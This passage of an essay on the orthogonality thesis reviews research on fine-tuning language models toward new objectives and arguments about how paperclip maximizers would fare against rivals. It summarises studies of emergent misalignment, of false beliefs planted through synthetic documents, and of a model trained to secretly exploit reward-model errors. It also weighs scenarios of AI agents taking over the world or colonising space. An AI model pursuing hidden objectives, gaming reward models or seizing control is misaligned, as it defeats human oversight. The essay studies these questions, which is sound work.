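Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network's representations of these tokens started out random, so it had to learn from examples that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned the order only roughly, so it couldn't judge distances accurately enough to compute a force that depends on them. The best linear prediction of a bin's position from its representation explained 86 per cent of the variation, and the order of nearby bins was badly scrambled.

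More data helped. In a simpler test with one coordinate, the unexplained share of the variation was about

$$0.52 \times D^{-1.15} \times V^{1.33},$$

with $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins. By this formula, twice as many bins need about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. At the scale of the original experiment, however, the gains from more data slowed markedly. Giving each bin a longer list of numbers made no difference beyond a length of about eight. Using fewer bins worked far better, and so did abandoning bins altogether and giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. (With ordinary numbers, the researchers also had to add noise during training to stop small errors from building up.)

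Even with this repair, when the network was given the planet's last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly, and the Newtonian force much less well. The network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. When the researchers gave it only the last two positions, the probes instead captured about 99.9 per cent of the variation in force, but only about 90 per cent of the variation in the ellipse.

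The network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately, which counts against the expectation that better predictors converge on the variables of physics. Kepler's method worked better for this task because fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages out noise. The two networks had the same data and objective but learned different native variables because one had a longer memory. The difference was a matter of degree, since the probes still captured about 90 per cent of the variation in the other network's variables.

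Liu and colleagues used a simpler world than Vafa and colleagues, with the strength of the star's gravity fixed, and they used probes instead of training the network on a new task. They therefore haven't shown that the network with the short memory would learn a goal about force from fewer examples, though it seems likely. Their results support the defenders of orthogonality in one respect, because a designer who wanted an agent to pursue a goal about force could make force easy to represent by changing the input format and the length of the memory, without building any knowledge of gravity into the network.

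### What a shared ontology would settle

The experiments suggest that neural networks partly agree about which variables they learn. Networks trained on the same kind of data agree closely, and networks trained on pictures agree with those trained on text about broad categories, but the details of what a network learns depend on its task and design. This is too little agreement to list goals that every capable agent would find hard to pursue efficiently.

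Full agreement might not produce a useful list either. If Wentworth is right, capable agents will all leave out information that noise destroys before it travels far, such as the exact motion of each molecule in a distant bottle. Goals about such details would be hard for all of them to pursue efficiently. But an agent could neither observe the details from a distance nor control them, so these goals are intractable, and strong orthogonality exempts intractable goals. Critics need something that every capable agent leaves out but could still affect if it cared. The 17th roll of the die doesn't qualify, because an agent that cares about it from the start can write it down.

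Agreement among networks would help the defenders' case for ordinary goals. If every capable agent has a concept of a paperclip, none of them needs an interpreter or new data to want paperclips. Wentworth himself is interested in human values. People care about trees and windows, not fluctuations in quantum fields, so an AI that shared our abstractions would already have most of the concepts needed to describe what we want.

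Having those concepts wouldn't give an AI the same goals. Learning about inclusive fitness doesn't make biology students want to maximise it. Two agents could agree completely about what a paperclip is even if one collects paperclips and the other melts them down.

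## Giving a language model a new objective

A large language model learns most of its concepts in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict text. By the end it can explain paperclips and inclusive fitness but, like the biology students, it doesn't pursue either. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on much less data to behave in a particular way. The amount of change this takes is a rough measure of how hard it is to give an objective to a network that already has the relevant concepts. If defenders of orthogonality are right that the extra difficulty stops mattering for very capable agents, the change should be small and shouldn't grow as models get larger.

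### Intrinsic dimension

Fine-tuning usually adjusts all of a model's parameters, though most of those adjustments may be unnecessary. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers they could train and still get most of the benefit. Their method keeps the pretrained parameters $\theta_0$ fixed and trains a short list $v$ of $d$ numbers, so that the model's parameters become

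$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pv,$$

where $P$ is a fixed random matrix that spreads the $d$ numbers across the whole model. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that gives at least 90 per cent of the score from full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85 per cent of answers right, the target is 76.5 per cent.

One task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed 207 trained numbers. The smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896, and two older models, BERT-Large and BERT-Base, needed 1,037 and 1,608. At 32 bits each, 207 numbers take up about 6,600 bits, fewer than the 10,000 bits of the interpreter in the earlier example.

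Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret intrinsic dimension as the length of a task's description for someone who already has the pretrained model. In the chain rule's notation, intrinsic dimension is a crude estimate of $K(G \mid A^*)$. They also retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling, although pretraining included no examples of the tasks.

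Across a wider set of models, larger ones tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension. But these were existing models that also differed in training method, because training a matched series would have been too expensive. The 90 per cent target is also lenient. On a yes-or-no task where guessing gets half the answers right, 90 per cent of a score of 85 is 76.5, which is only about three quarters of the way from guessing to 85.

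### Thirteen parameters

More recent work has made the change far smaller. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, by adjusting 13 numbers that take up 26 bytes. The model attempted school maths problems and received a reward whenever its final answer was right. After training, it solved 91 per cent of the problems in a standard test.

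The paper gives two different scores on that test for the model before this training, 76 and 88.2 per cent, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The average over six maths tests, most of them harder, is more informative. Training 13 numbers raised it from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, while training all the parameters instead raised it to 55.2 per cent. Thirteen numbers gave about two thirds of the full improvement, and 196 gave 87 per cent.

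A small change to a model can still take a lot of training to find. On the school problems, training used 7,500 questions, with four attempts at each in three passes, so setting 208 bits took 90,000 graded attempts. With so few numbers to adjust, training the model to imitate written solutions reached 83 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for reward-based training. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from written solutions also has to absorb details of their wording, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

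Larger models needed smaller changes. In the same six tests, training 16 numbers gave a 3-billion-parameter model only 29 per cent of its full improvement, while training 13 gave the 7-billion-parameter model two thirds of its own. Morris and colleagues expect that developers will be able to train models with trillions of parameters for many tasks by adjusting a handful of numbers.

The model is unlikely to have learned any mathematics from a change of 26 bytes. The method can only recombine the few strongest patterns already present in each layer's parameters. Morris and colleagues propose that the model already had the knowledge and changed mainly in style, for example by writing longer answers, which are known to improve maths scores. They also found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to perform equally well, possibly because Qwen's pretraining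 data included similar problems. They only ran experiments in mathematics.

### The shortest program that uses the model

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give a definition that covers prompts and training data as well as parameters. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $T$ a task and $\delta$ a target score. The task's complexity relative to the model is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model:

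$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\,\text{len}(p) : \text{score}_T(p, \theta) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

A program can contain a prompt, examples for further training, or an adapter (a small set of extra parameters that modify the model). Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so every measured length is an upper limit on it.

Olmo3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, solved fewer than 30 per cent of the school maths problems after pretraining. With a program of 4,358 bits, it solved 72.2 per cent. A program roughly 275 times as long, at about 1.2 million bits, raised the score only to 78.4 per cent. A smaller model, Olmo3-7B, improved markedly at translating English into French with a program of 3,992 bits.

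These programs also depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried programs on a network with Olmo3-7B's design but random parameters, and none solved more than 1.1 per cent of the maths problems, whereas the pretrained network reached 67.6 per cent.

The shortest programs mostly worked by putting examples into the prompt. A program can therefore be short but still add some computation to every answer, because the model has to process the examples each time. Changing the model's parameters doesn't necessarily add any.

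Some abilities were present but took a great deal of information to bring out. After pretraining, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the model itself, to reach its best maths score. After its developers had fine-tuned it for general use, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference, and the best score was higher. But the developers' data included training problems for the same test, which may explain part of the drop in program length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models of three sizes but do not report that the programs get shorter as models grow.

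However large a model is, it must be given all the information in an objective that is new to it. Suppose someone wants a model to type a particular random 1,000-digit number. The number takes about 3,300 bits to specify, so it can't fit into 13 parameters of 16 bits each. A larger model still needs all 3,300 bits, although they make up a smaller share of its memory. This is what the defenders predict about description length.

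### Bad medical advice and nothing else

The tasks so far were ones that developers want models to do well. Researchers have also compared two objectives that fit the same training data and found that one was easier to learn. They started from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field starts to behave badly in unrelated fields.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 40 per cent of general questions. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could learn to give bad medical advice without also behaving badly on other topics.

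Adding good advice on other subjects didn't work. When one sixth of the examples were bad, the model still became generally misaligned. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. They succeeded by penalizing the model during training when its answers on other subjects moved away from the original model's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

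To find out why training prefers the general solution, Turner and colleagues compared the two in several ways. They measured efficiency by scaling each learned change up or down and checking how well the model then fitted the medical examples. The general solution fitted them better, and it did so with a smaller change to the parameters. To measure stability, they mixed random noise into the change $x$:

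$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y,$$

where $y$ is noise at right angles to $x$ and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount. The narrow solution deteriorated faster at every noise level. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the medical examples, the narrow model turned into a generally misaligned one.

Surprisingly, the general solution fits purely medical data better than the narrow one. In the comments, one of the researchers suggests that this may be because the narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and its mistakes add a lot to the loss. Suppose it assigns the bad answer a probability of 0.9 when it classifies a question as medical. Under the logarithmic loss used for Solomonoff's predictor, the error is about 0.11. If it misclassifies a question about jaw pain as non-medical and assigns the bad answer 0.01, the error is 4.6.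 One such mistake in 50 questions nearly doubles the average error. The general model never makes this mistake because it gives bad advice whether or not a question is medical.

"Give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else" has an extra condition, as "grue" does in English. The model could still learn this objective, but it required extra examples from other subjects and a penalty during training. Neither is needed once training has finished. An agent that keeps learning would need the penalty to stay in place, because more training on medical examples would otherwise move it back towards the general solution. Critics have this kind of recurring requirement in mind, though the agent would be under less pressure to change if it also learned from ordinary questions on other subjects.

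Later studies partly support the idea that fine-tuning favors the general solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the schedule of narrow fine-tuning and found no strong run that fitted the data as well and left the model better behaved elsewhere. But "general misalignment" may not be a single objective. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested 8 models with 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

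The effect can also depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After correcting for length, the researchers could make the same model misaligned and then well behaved again several times. We therefore can't tell precisely how hard each objective is to instill from any one of these experiments.

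### Facts that a model resists

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false beliefs, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model. For each belief, they had another AI write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They then fine-tuned the model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

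The claims ranged from believable to absurd. One was that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival league, another that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and a third that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model treated most of the believable claims as true, using them in practical tasks and defending them when another AI argued with it over several turns.

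The same amount of training had a shallower effect when the claims were most absurd. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. The best predictor of success was the probability the original model gave to the false claim, which accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation on most measures.

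Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of parameters they trained. When they used the smallest standard adapter, with about one sixty-fourth of the usual number, training instilled the beliefs much less effectively. Training for ten passes through the documents instead of one restored most of the effect. A very small update can therefore be enough, but finding a smaller update may take more computation.

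The researchers report that implanted beliefs stayed equally deep or became deeper as models grew. This is encouraging for the defenders, because larger models have more knowledge that contradicts a false claim and so might have resisted it more. A new goal should meet less of this resistance, since facts aren't evidence against wanting something. It could still conflict with behaviour that earlier training rewarded, but these experiments did not test for that.

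### Doing whatever reward models prefer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues came closest to deliberately giving a language model an unusual objective. Developers often train a reward model, a program that imitates human ratings, and use it to score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues wanted a language model that would do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when users would dislike the result.

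The researchers first invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 documents that described these errors as the findings of a scientific study. On multiple-choice questions about the study, the model's average probability for the right answer rose from 42 to 90 per cent. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, using 74,177 sample answers followed by 100 steps of reinforcement learning. They left out the other five to test whether the model had learned a general objective or only a collection of habits.

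The original model happened to behave in ways the five errors would reward in 17 per cent of the cases where they applied. This rose to 20 per cent after training on the documents alone, and to 45 per cent after the full training, although the model had never been trained to exploit those five errors. When the researchers left out the documents but did the rest of the training, the figure was 20 per cent.

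So the model needed both the knowledge and the training. Reading about the errors barely changed its behaviour, but once it had the concept, rewarding some of the related behaviours made the others more common too. Evolution could not work this way with inclusive fitness, because the organisms it shaped had no concept of it.

The learned objective also extended to errors that the model first read about in a prompt. Like the agent with the sealed envelope, the model could pursue an objective before it knew what the objective would require. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with blocks of computer code. When asked about a different article, the model sometimes put a pointless code block in its answer. Models trained without the documents did this too, but less on average.

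If each document was about 1,000 tokens long, the whole set came to half a billion tokens, a small fraction of the trillions used to pretrain large models. The result was incomplete, since the model passed up more than half of its chances to exploit the five errors. More reinforcement learning made its answers increasingly incoherent, which Marks and colleagues attribute to a reward that didn't measure the general quality of an answer.

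The researchers count a model as having an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including settings that weren't in its training. Under the distinction drawn for worms and humans, such an objective could be a revealed goal without being an internal one. The researchers did not test whether the model would protect the objective from later training or give up other objectives for it, which would be better evidence of a final goal.

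In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents. They trained the model on pairs of answers, one that exploited many errors and one that exploited few, and it again extended the behaviour to errors left out of the pairs. Training it only to imitate the exploiting answers did not have this effect. They also found an internal signal that was active both when the model exploited an error and when it read the documents. In the original model, the same signal had responded to technical subjects, including machine learning, so training may have repurposed it.

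Researchers now routinely give language models unusual behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation.

### Objectives that nobody writes about

All of these objectives use concepts that people write about. Even the invented errors combine familiar things like recipes and chocolate. A language model can therefore learn such an objective largely by strengthening patterns it already has. Zhang and colleagues saw direct signs of this when they found that a model's internal state on a test question before narrow fine-tuning predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

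A larger model may need fewer trained numbers to take on a new objective because it has learned more patterns to choose from. If so, most of the learning that objective requires happened during pretraining. For ordinary goals, this supports orthogonality, because developers do the pretraining anyway and every objective that uses the same concepts benefits from it.

Pretraining helps much less with a variable that the training data never name or describe, such as force for the orbit-predicting network. To test the defenders' claim where it is most in doubt, researchers could train models of several sizes to control such a variable, then record how much data and computation each model needed and how many of its parameters changed. If all three fell as models got larger, the advantage of size would extend beyond objectives that people have already described.

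## A paperclip maximizer with rivals

Giving an agent an unusual goal can be hard, but the designer only has to do it once. If having the goal also slows the agent down from day to day, the agent may lose to rivals with other goals. Yudkowsky's argument that the goal need not slow it down begins with the aliens who pay for paperclips.

### Working for the aliens

In one version of Arbital's example, the aliens raise their offer to a galaxy's worth of resources per paperclip. People who believed the offer would put paperclips ahead of almost everything, but they would still harvest food and eat it, because they couldn't make many paperclips while starving. They would also do research and build factories. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could follow the same plans.

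By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximizer would study electromagnetism even if it were curious only about paperclips. Anyone who thinks that neglecting the subject would put it at a disadvantage must think that studying it eventually leads to more paperclips. If a person can see that, an agent that is at least as clever can see it too.

Taylor objects that the argument replaces a strange goal with a strange belief. The people in the story want ordinary things, and they make paperclips only because of what they believe about aliens. Beliefs and goals can stand in for each other like this because an agent's choices depend on the two multiplied together. An agent that gives probability $P(w)$ to each possible world $w$ picks the action $a$ with the highest

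$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w).$$

Doubling the probability of every rainy world and halving every utility in those worlds leaves the sum unchanged. Rescaling the probabilities so they add up to 1 doesn't change which action is best. So someone who takes an umbrella because rain seems likely can behave just like someone who gives rain half the odds but cares twice as much about what happens if it rains.

An agent's beliefs change as it becomes more intelligent. Taylor argues that if goals and beliefs are interchangeable, we shouldn't expect goals to be independent of intelligence either. With more thought, the paid workers would change their minds about which aliens were honest and what those aliens would pay for, so they would behave differently.

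An agent whose final goal is to make paperclips avoids some of this problem, because it doesn't care whether the aliens are honest. It still has to decide what counts as a paperclip. A commenter on Arbital asks whether it would loosen its concept of a paperclip after learning that static electricity can hold papers together. The paid workers could try to guess what the aliens meant, but the agent can only consult its own concept. As with carbon-14, the answer affects which goal the agent ends up with, but not how well it can plan.

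The alien argument has another limit, which matters more once there are rivals. It compares two groups that pursue the same goal for different reasons. The paid workers need to know what a paperclip is just as the aliens do, so any effort this takes cancels out. A real rival may want something that takes less effort to keep track of, and the argument doesn't cover that case.

### Ninety-five per cent as efficient

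Christiano raised the question of efficiency in the comments on Arbital, after seeing how confident other readers were that the thesis was true. Yudkowsky had given it a probability of 99 per cent.

With enough computing power, even a very crude search can find good plans for almost any goal, so the thesis is easy to defend if waste doesn't matter. Real agents have limited resources, and Christiano thought the thesis should cover efficiency too. Yudkowsky replied with a test of 95 per cent cognitive efficiency, which assumes equal resources and also requires about 100 per cent of other agents' technological sophistication. Christiano had in mind a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap vanishes as agents become more sophisticated. He considered 99 per cent confidence far too high even if the test required only 50 per cent efficiency, but he would at least call that version "very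 likely".

He suggested several ways in which an agent might permanently lose a fixed share of its efficiency:

- A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the agent's goal. Keeping them in check takes constant effort. An agent with very simple values might save some of that effort by letting its character shift with competitive pressure.
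- The most useful learning algorithms may naturally optimize what the agent senses. Redirecting them towards things in the outside world might always take a fixed fraction of its resources.
- General-purpose machinery may not exist at every level. If an agent devotes only a billionth of its storage and internal communication to its goal, the goal can't inform its smallest decisions. This does no harm if the same small decisions suit every goal. If they don't, an agent with a more complex goal has at least slightly more work to do.

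Christiano put more weight on how little anyone understands such agents than on any of these possibilities. He also thought human values were much more likely to be lost than paperclips.

Yudkowsky asked whether an agent that met his test would be at any serious disadvantage in colonising galaxies or in a race to take over the world. Christiano called the loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He still preferred the stricter standard because it is easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent. He argued that researchers who aim for efficiency approaching 100 per cent are less likely to make that mistake.

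### How much a small handicap matters

Christiano supported this judgement with a toy model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Luck typically changes a project's productivity by a factor of two in either direction. The logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so the difference between the two projects' logarithms has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\ln 2$, or about 0.98.

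A 5 per cent handicap lowers one project's average by only 0.05 on this scale, so luck nearly always matters more. The handicapped project wins about 48 per cent of the time. With a 50 per cent handicap, it still wins about 24 per cent.

Christiano adds that the disadvantage grows over time if the luck averages out. Suppose the contest lasts for $T$ periods with independent luck in each, and the project with the higher average log productivity wins. A project with a handicap of $h$ in every period then wins with probability

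$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{T}\,\ln(1-h)}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $x$. Over 100 periods, a project with a 5 per cent handicap wins only about 30 per cent of the time.

| Handicap in every period | 1 period | 100 periods | 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| 1% | 50% | 46% | 15% |
| 5% | 48% | 30% | under 1% |
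| 50% | 24% | under 1% | under 1% |

A paperclip maximizer at 95 per cent efficiency would therefore pass Yudkowsky's test and still be almost certain to lose a long enough contest. The handicap takes longer to show if an early lucky discovery keeps helping for decades, because the periods then aren't independent.

A handicap also matters more when there are more rivals, because a project must be exceptionally lucky to beat them all. A 5 per cent handicap reduces the chance of beating a single rival by about 4 per cent of its original value. Against 100 equal rivals in one period, it reduces the chance of winning by about 17 per cent, from 0.99 to 0.82 per cent.

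A one-off loss has far less effect. If the project loses 5 per cent in the first of 100 periods and nothing after that, it wins 49.8 per cent of the time. The difference is just as clear when agents reinvest what they gain. If two agents each double their resources every year, and one loses a day at the start learning what a paperclip is, it stays a day behind, with about 0.2 per cent less than its rival. If its goal instead slows its growth by 5 per cent, it doubles 95 times while its rival doubles 100 times, and it ends up with one thirty-second as much.

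### Does it help to want intelligence for its own sake?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that a paperclip maximizer's handicap recurs. The maximizer has to translate between physics and its human-scale concept of bent wire. It also has to keep valuing paperclips after learning that it does so only because of an accident of training, reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive, and hold off rivals that pursue capability directly.

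In the essay, lumpenspace accepts that the maximizer can do science and gather resources as a means to making paperclips, but denies that this settles which agents survive a long contest. Intelligence helps in nearly every way of life, unlike a claw, which helps an animal in one, so lumpenspace expects selection to favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake.

But if intelligence is useful for nearly everything, agents with nearly every goal have a reason to acquire it. Wanting it for its own sake can even make an agent less effective. Arbital's entry on instrumental goals compares this to chess programs. A program could have one part that always tries to protect the queen and another that always tries to control the centre, with the two bidding for each move. The best programs instead choose moves by how they affect the chance of winning, so they will give up the queen when that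 helps. Similarly, an agent that wants intelligence only as a means would build a weapon when it needed one, while an agent that values intelligence as an end might build another computer instead.

A rival that values intelligence also needs a concept of intelligence. One commenter on the essay pointed out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, just as there are endless kinds of mathematics to learn. The rival has to decide which of them count, and its answer has to still apply when its ontology changes. Intelligence may be easier than a paperclip to define in terms of basic physics, but nobody has given such a definition, and it isn't obvious that one exists. So the essay's comparison isn't simply between an agent that has to translate its goal and one that doesn't.

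Other commenters made different objections:

- The orthogonality thesis was never a claim that all goals are equally likely to emerge from competition, which one commenter called trivially false.
- An agent can know that its goal is an accident and not care. People know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and they go on loving them.
- Competition doesn't always reward intelligence. Ants do extremely well by being suited to their surroundings. If small AI agents could copy themselves almost for free and steal useful mechanisms from one another, huge numbers of them might outcompete a few very intelligent ones.

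Lumpenspace answered the last objection by saying that ants aren't competing to rule the universe, and that people could easily change the ants' environment faster than they can adapt. This is a fair reply for ants, but less so for software that evolves much faster than ants do.

The first objection is correct that design and competition raise separate questions, but competition still matters to the strong thesis. If keeping a goal takes a fixed share of an agent's resources, even an agent whose designer understands intelligence perfectly will lose that share, and competition with rivals only makes the loss easier to see.

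Nobody has measured the translation cost. The essay gives no estimate, and Arbital's 5 per cent is a number chosen for the sake of argument. Lumpenspace names some evidence that would count against the selection argument, such as agents that optimize for intelligence routinely losing to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments. Researchers could test this by giving equally capable agents different final goals and having them compete for the same resources over many rounds. Until someone does, we won't know which of the handicaps in the table above applies to a paperclip maximizer.

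### Spread first, make paperclips later

A maximizer doesn't have to think about paperclips all the time. According to Arbital, an efficient planner can work out how to lay railway tracks for a cart of titanium without considering what the titanium is for. It needs to check its final goal only when a plan could have large and distant effects. For example, that check should stop it from building an independent superintelligence that wants only to lay tracks.

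The AI researcher Carl Shulman applied this idea to an extreme case, in which two civilisations set out to colonise space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can keep up by travelling at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then starting to create happy lives.

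Both civilisations would send out self-replicating probes, each carrying an AI, star charts and a vast library of technology. This data might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The Eudaimonians' instructions to create happy lives at the end might add a billionth to the data, or less if the probe only had to obey later orders from home. Since data would be a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman estimates that the instructions might slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Variation in the distances between stars would affect their progress far more.

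These numbers are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by many orders of magnitude to change the result. Shulman's penalty is proportional, not one-off, so even a proportional penalty can be harmless if the contest ends soon enough. The expansion of our universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the probes compete over only some billions of light years. In an infinite universe full of unclaimed galaxies, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take almost everything. In the toy model, an agent with a handicap of a trillionth would still have more than a 30 per cent chance of winning after $10^{23}$ periods.

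The same reasoning works for paperclips. A probe that carries a definition of a paperclip doesn't need to consult it between stars. If the probe's understanding of physics changes on the way, it can translate the definition once, on arrival. This avoids most of the repeated translation that lumpenspace describes, although the probe must still check any decision that could affect the final outcome.

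Christiano had made a similar argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), writing that evolution doesn't favour self-interest as such, because anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off predators, whatever their values. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) turned this idea into a premise for arguments about AI. The premise is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

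Christiano offered this as an assumption, but the researcher Wei Dai doubted that it should be the default. For example, people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. They may also care less than an AI does about the distant future, and so use up resources that the AI would save. Christiano had already acknowledged this second difference, but thought it might give the AI only a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value, and Christiano replied that he too worried about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future. These problems would affect a paperclip maximizer much less than they affect humans, because it could be as clever and patient as any of its rivals.

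### Locusts

In a 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith examines where strategy-stealing fails. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer can behave identically until the end, when one makes happiness and the other makes paperclips. If they are wasting resources by racing each other, both would gain from agreeing to slow down.

Neither of them can make that agreement with a locust, which likes burning resources. Suppose an agent can reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster by burning up the one it is in. Over 10 billion light years, that gives it a lead of 100 million light years, compared with Shulman's hundredth of a light year. A maximizer that wants to keep up has to burn galaxies too, and if it burns them all, it will have nothing left to make into paperclips.

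Shulman expects the waste to decline as the race goes on. Early on, burning one star system to gain speed can secure many others. By the end there is little left to win, so everyone except the locusts stops burning them. This assumes that a civilisation can defend what it keeps. If attack is easier than defence, the maximizer also has to match the locusts' weapons for as long as they are around. One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage, while Carlsmith was wary of how confidently people speak about wars in space.

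The locusts win because they don't need anything to be left over, and they would have the same advantage over agents that wanted staples or happy people. This supports the critics' claim that competition can favour some final goals over others, but the locusts' advantage doesn't come from concepts, translation or a goal's fit with an agent's learned ontology.

Carlsmith lists several other weaknesses of agents with good values. They may refuse to lie or steal, may have frail human bodies to protect, or may be unwilling to use a strategy that causes suffering. A paperclip maximizer has none of these problems. But like those agents, it has to spend resources to keep its descendants from wanting different things. Some rivals may not mind such changes, and they would save those resources.

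That saving could be small. Shulman points out that computers can compare redundant copies of their data and correct errors, which living things do much less reliably. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping between checks. If the agent keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of an error falls to about three in a trillion, and with five copies to about one in $10^{17}$. But copying protects only the bits, so a probe with a perfect copy of the definition of a paperclip may still interpret it differently after learning new physics, and two probes that learn different things may come to disagree. Copying also doesn't prevent the self-spreading internal processes that Christiano worried about, which can arise without any error in the stored goal and may take a lot of work to control.

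### If the maximizer has already won

A goal that handicaps an agent in a long contest doesn't hurt it much in a short one. The agent could get far enough ahead to stop all its rivals before selection eliminates it. Lumpenspace calls this the real crux, because an agent with a stupid goal would have to win only once.

The essay answers that the winner still needs intelligence, because it has to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its descendants across enormous distances. In the comments, lumpenspace compares the winner to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds for a time and then weakened and broke up.

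The winner would have hard problems to solve, but it could use its intelligence to solve them for the sake of making paperclips. Hard problems select for particular final goals only if there are agents with different goals. Rome and Britain had foreign rivals and were made up of people who wanted different things, whereas this agent has no rivals and its copies all want paperclips. If its goal takes up 5 per cent of its computation, it may make somewhat fewer paperclips, but nobody will replace it for being inefficient. It remains secure as long as its copies agree. If some of them come to want something else, it has rivals again, and they start with the same technology and a share of its resources.
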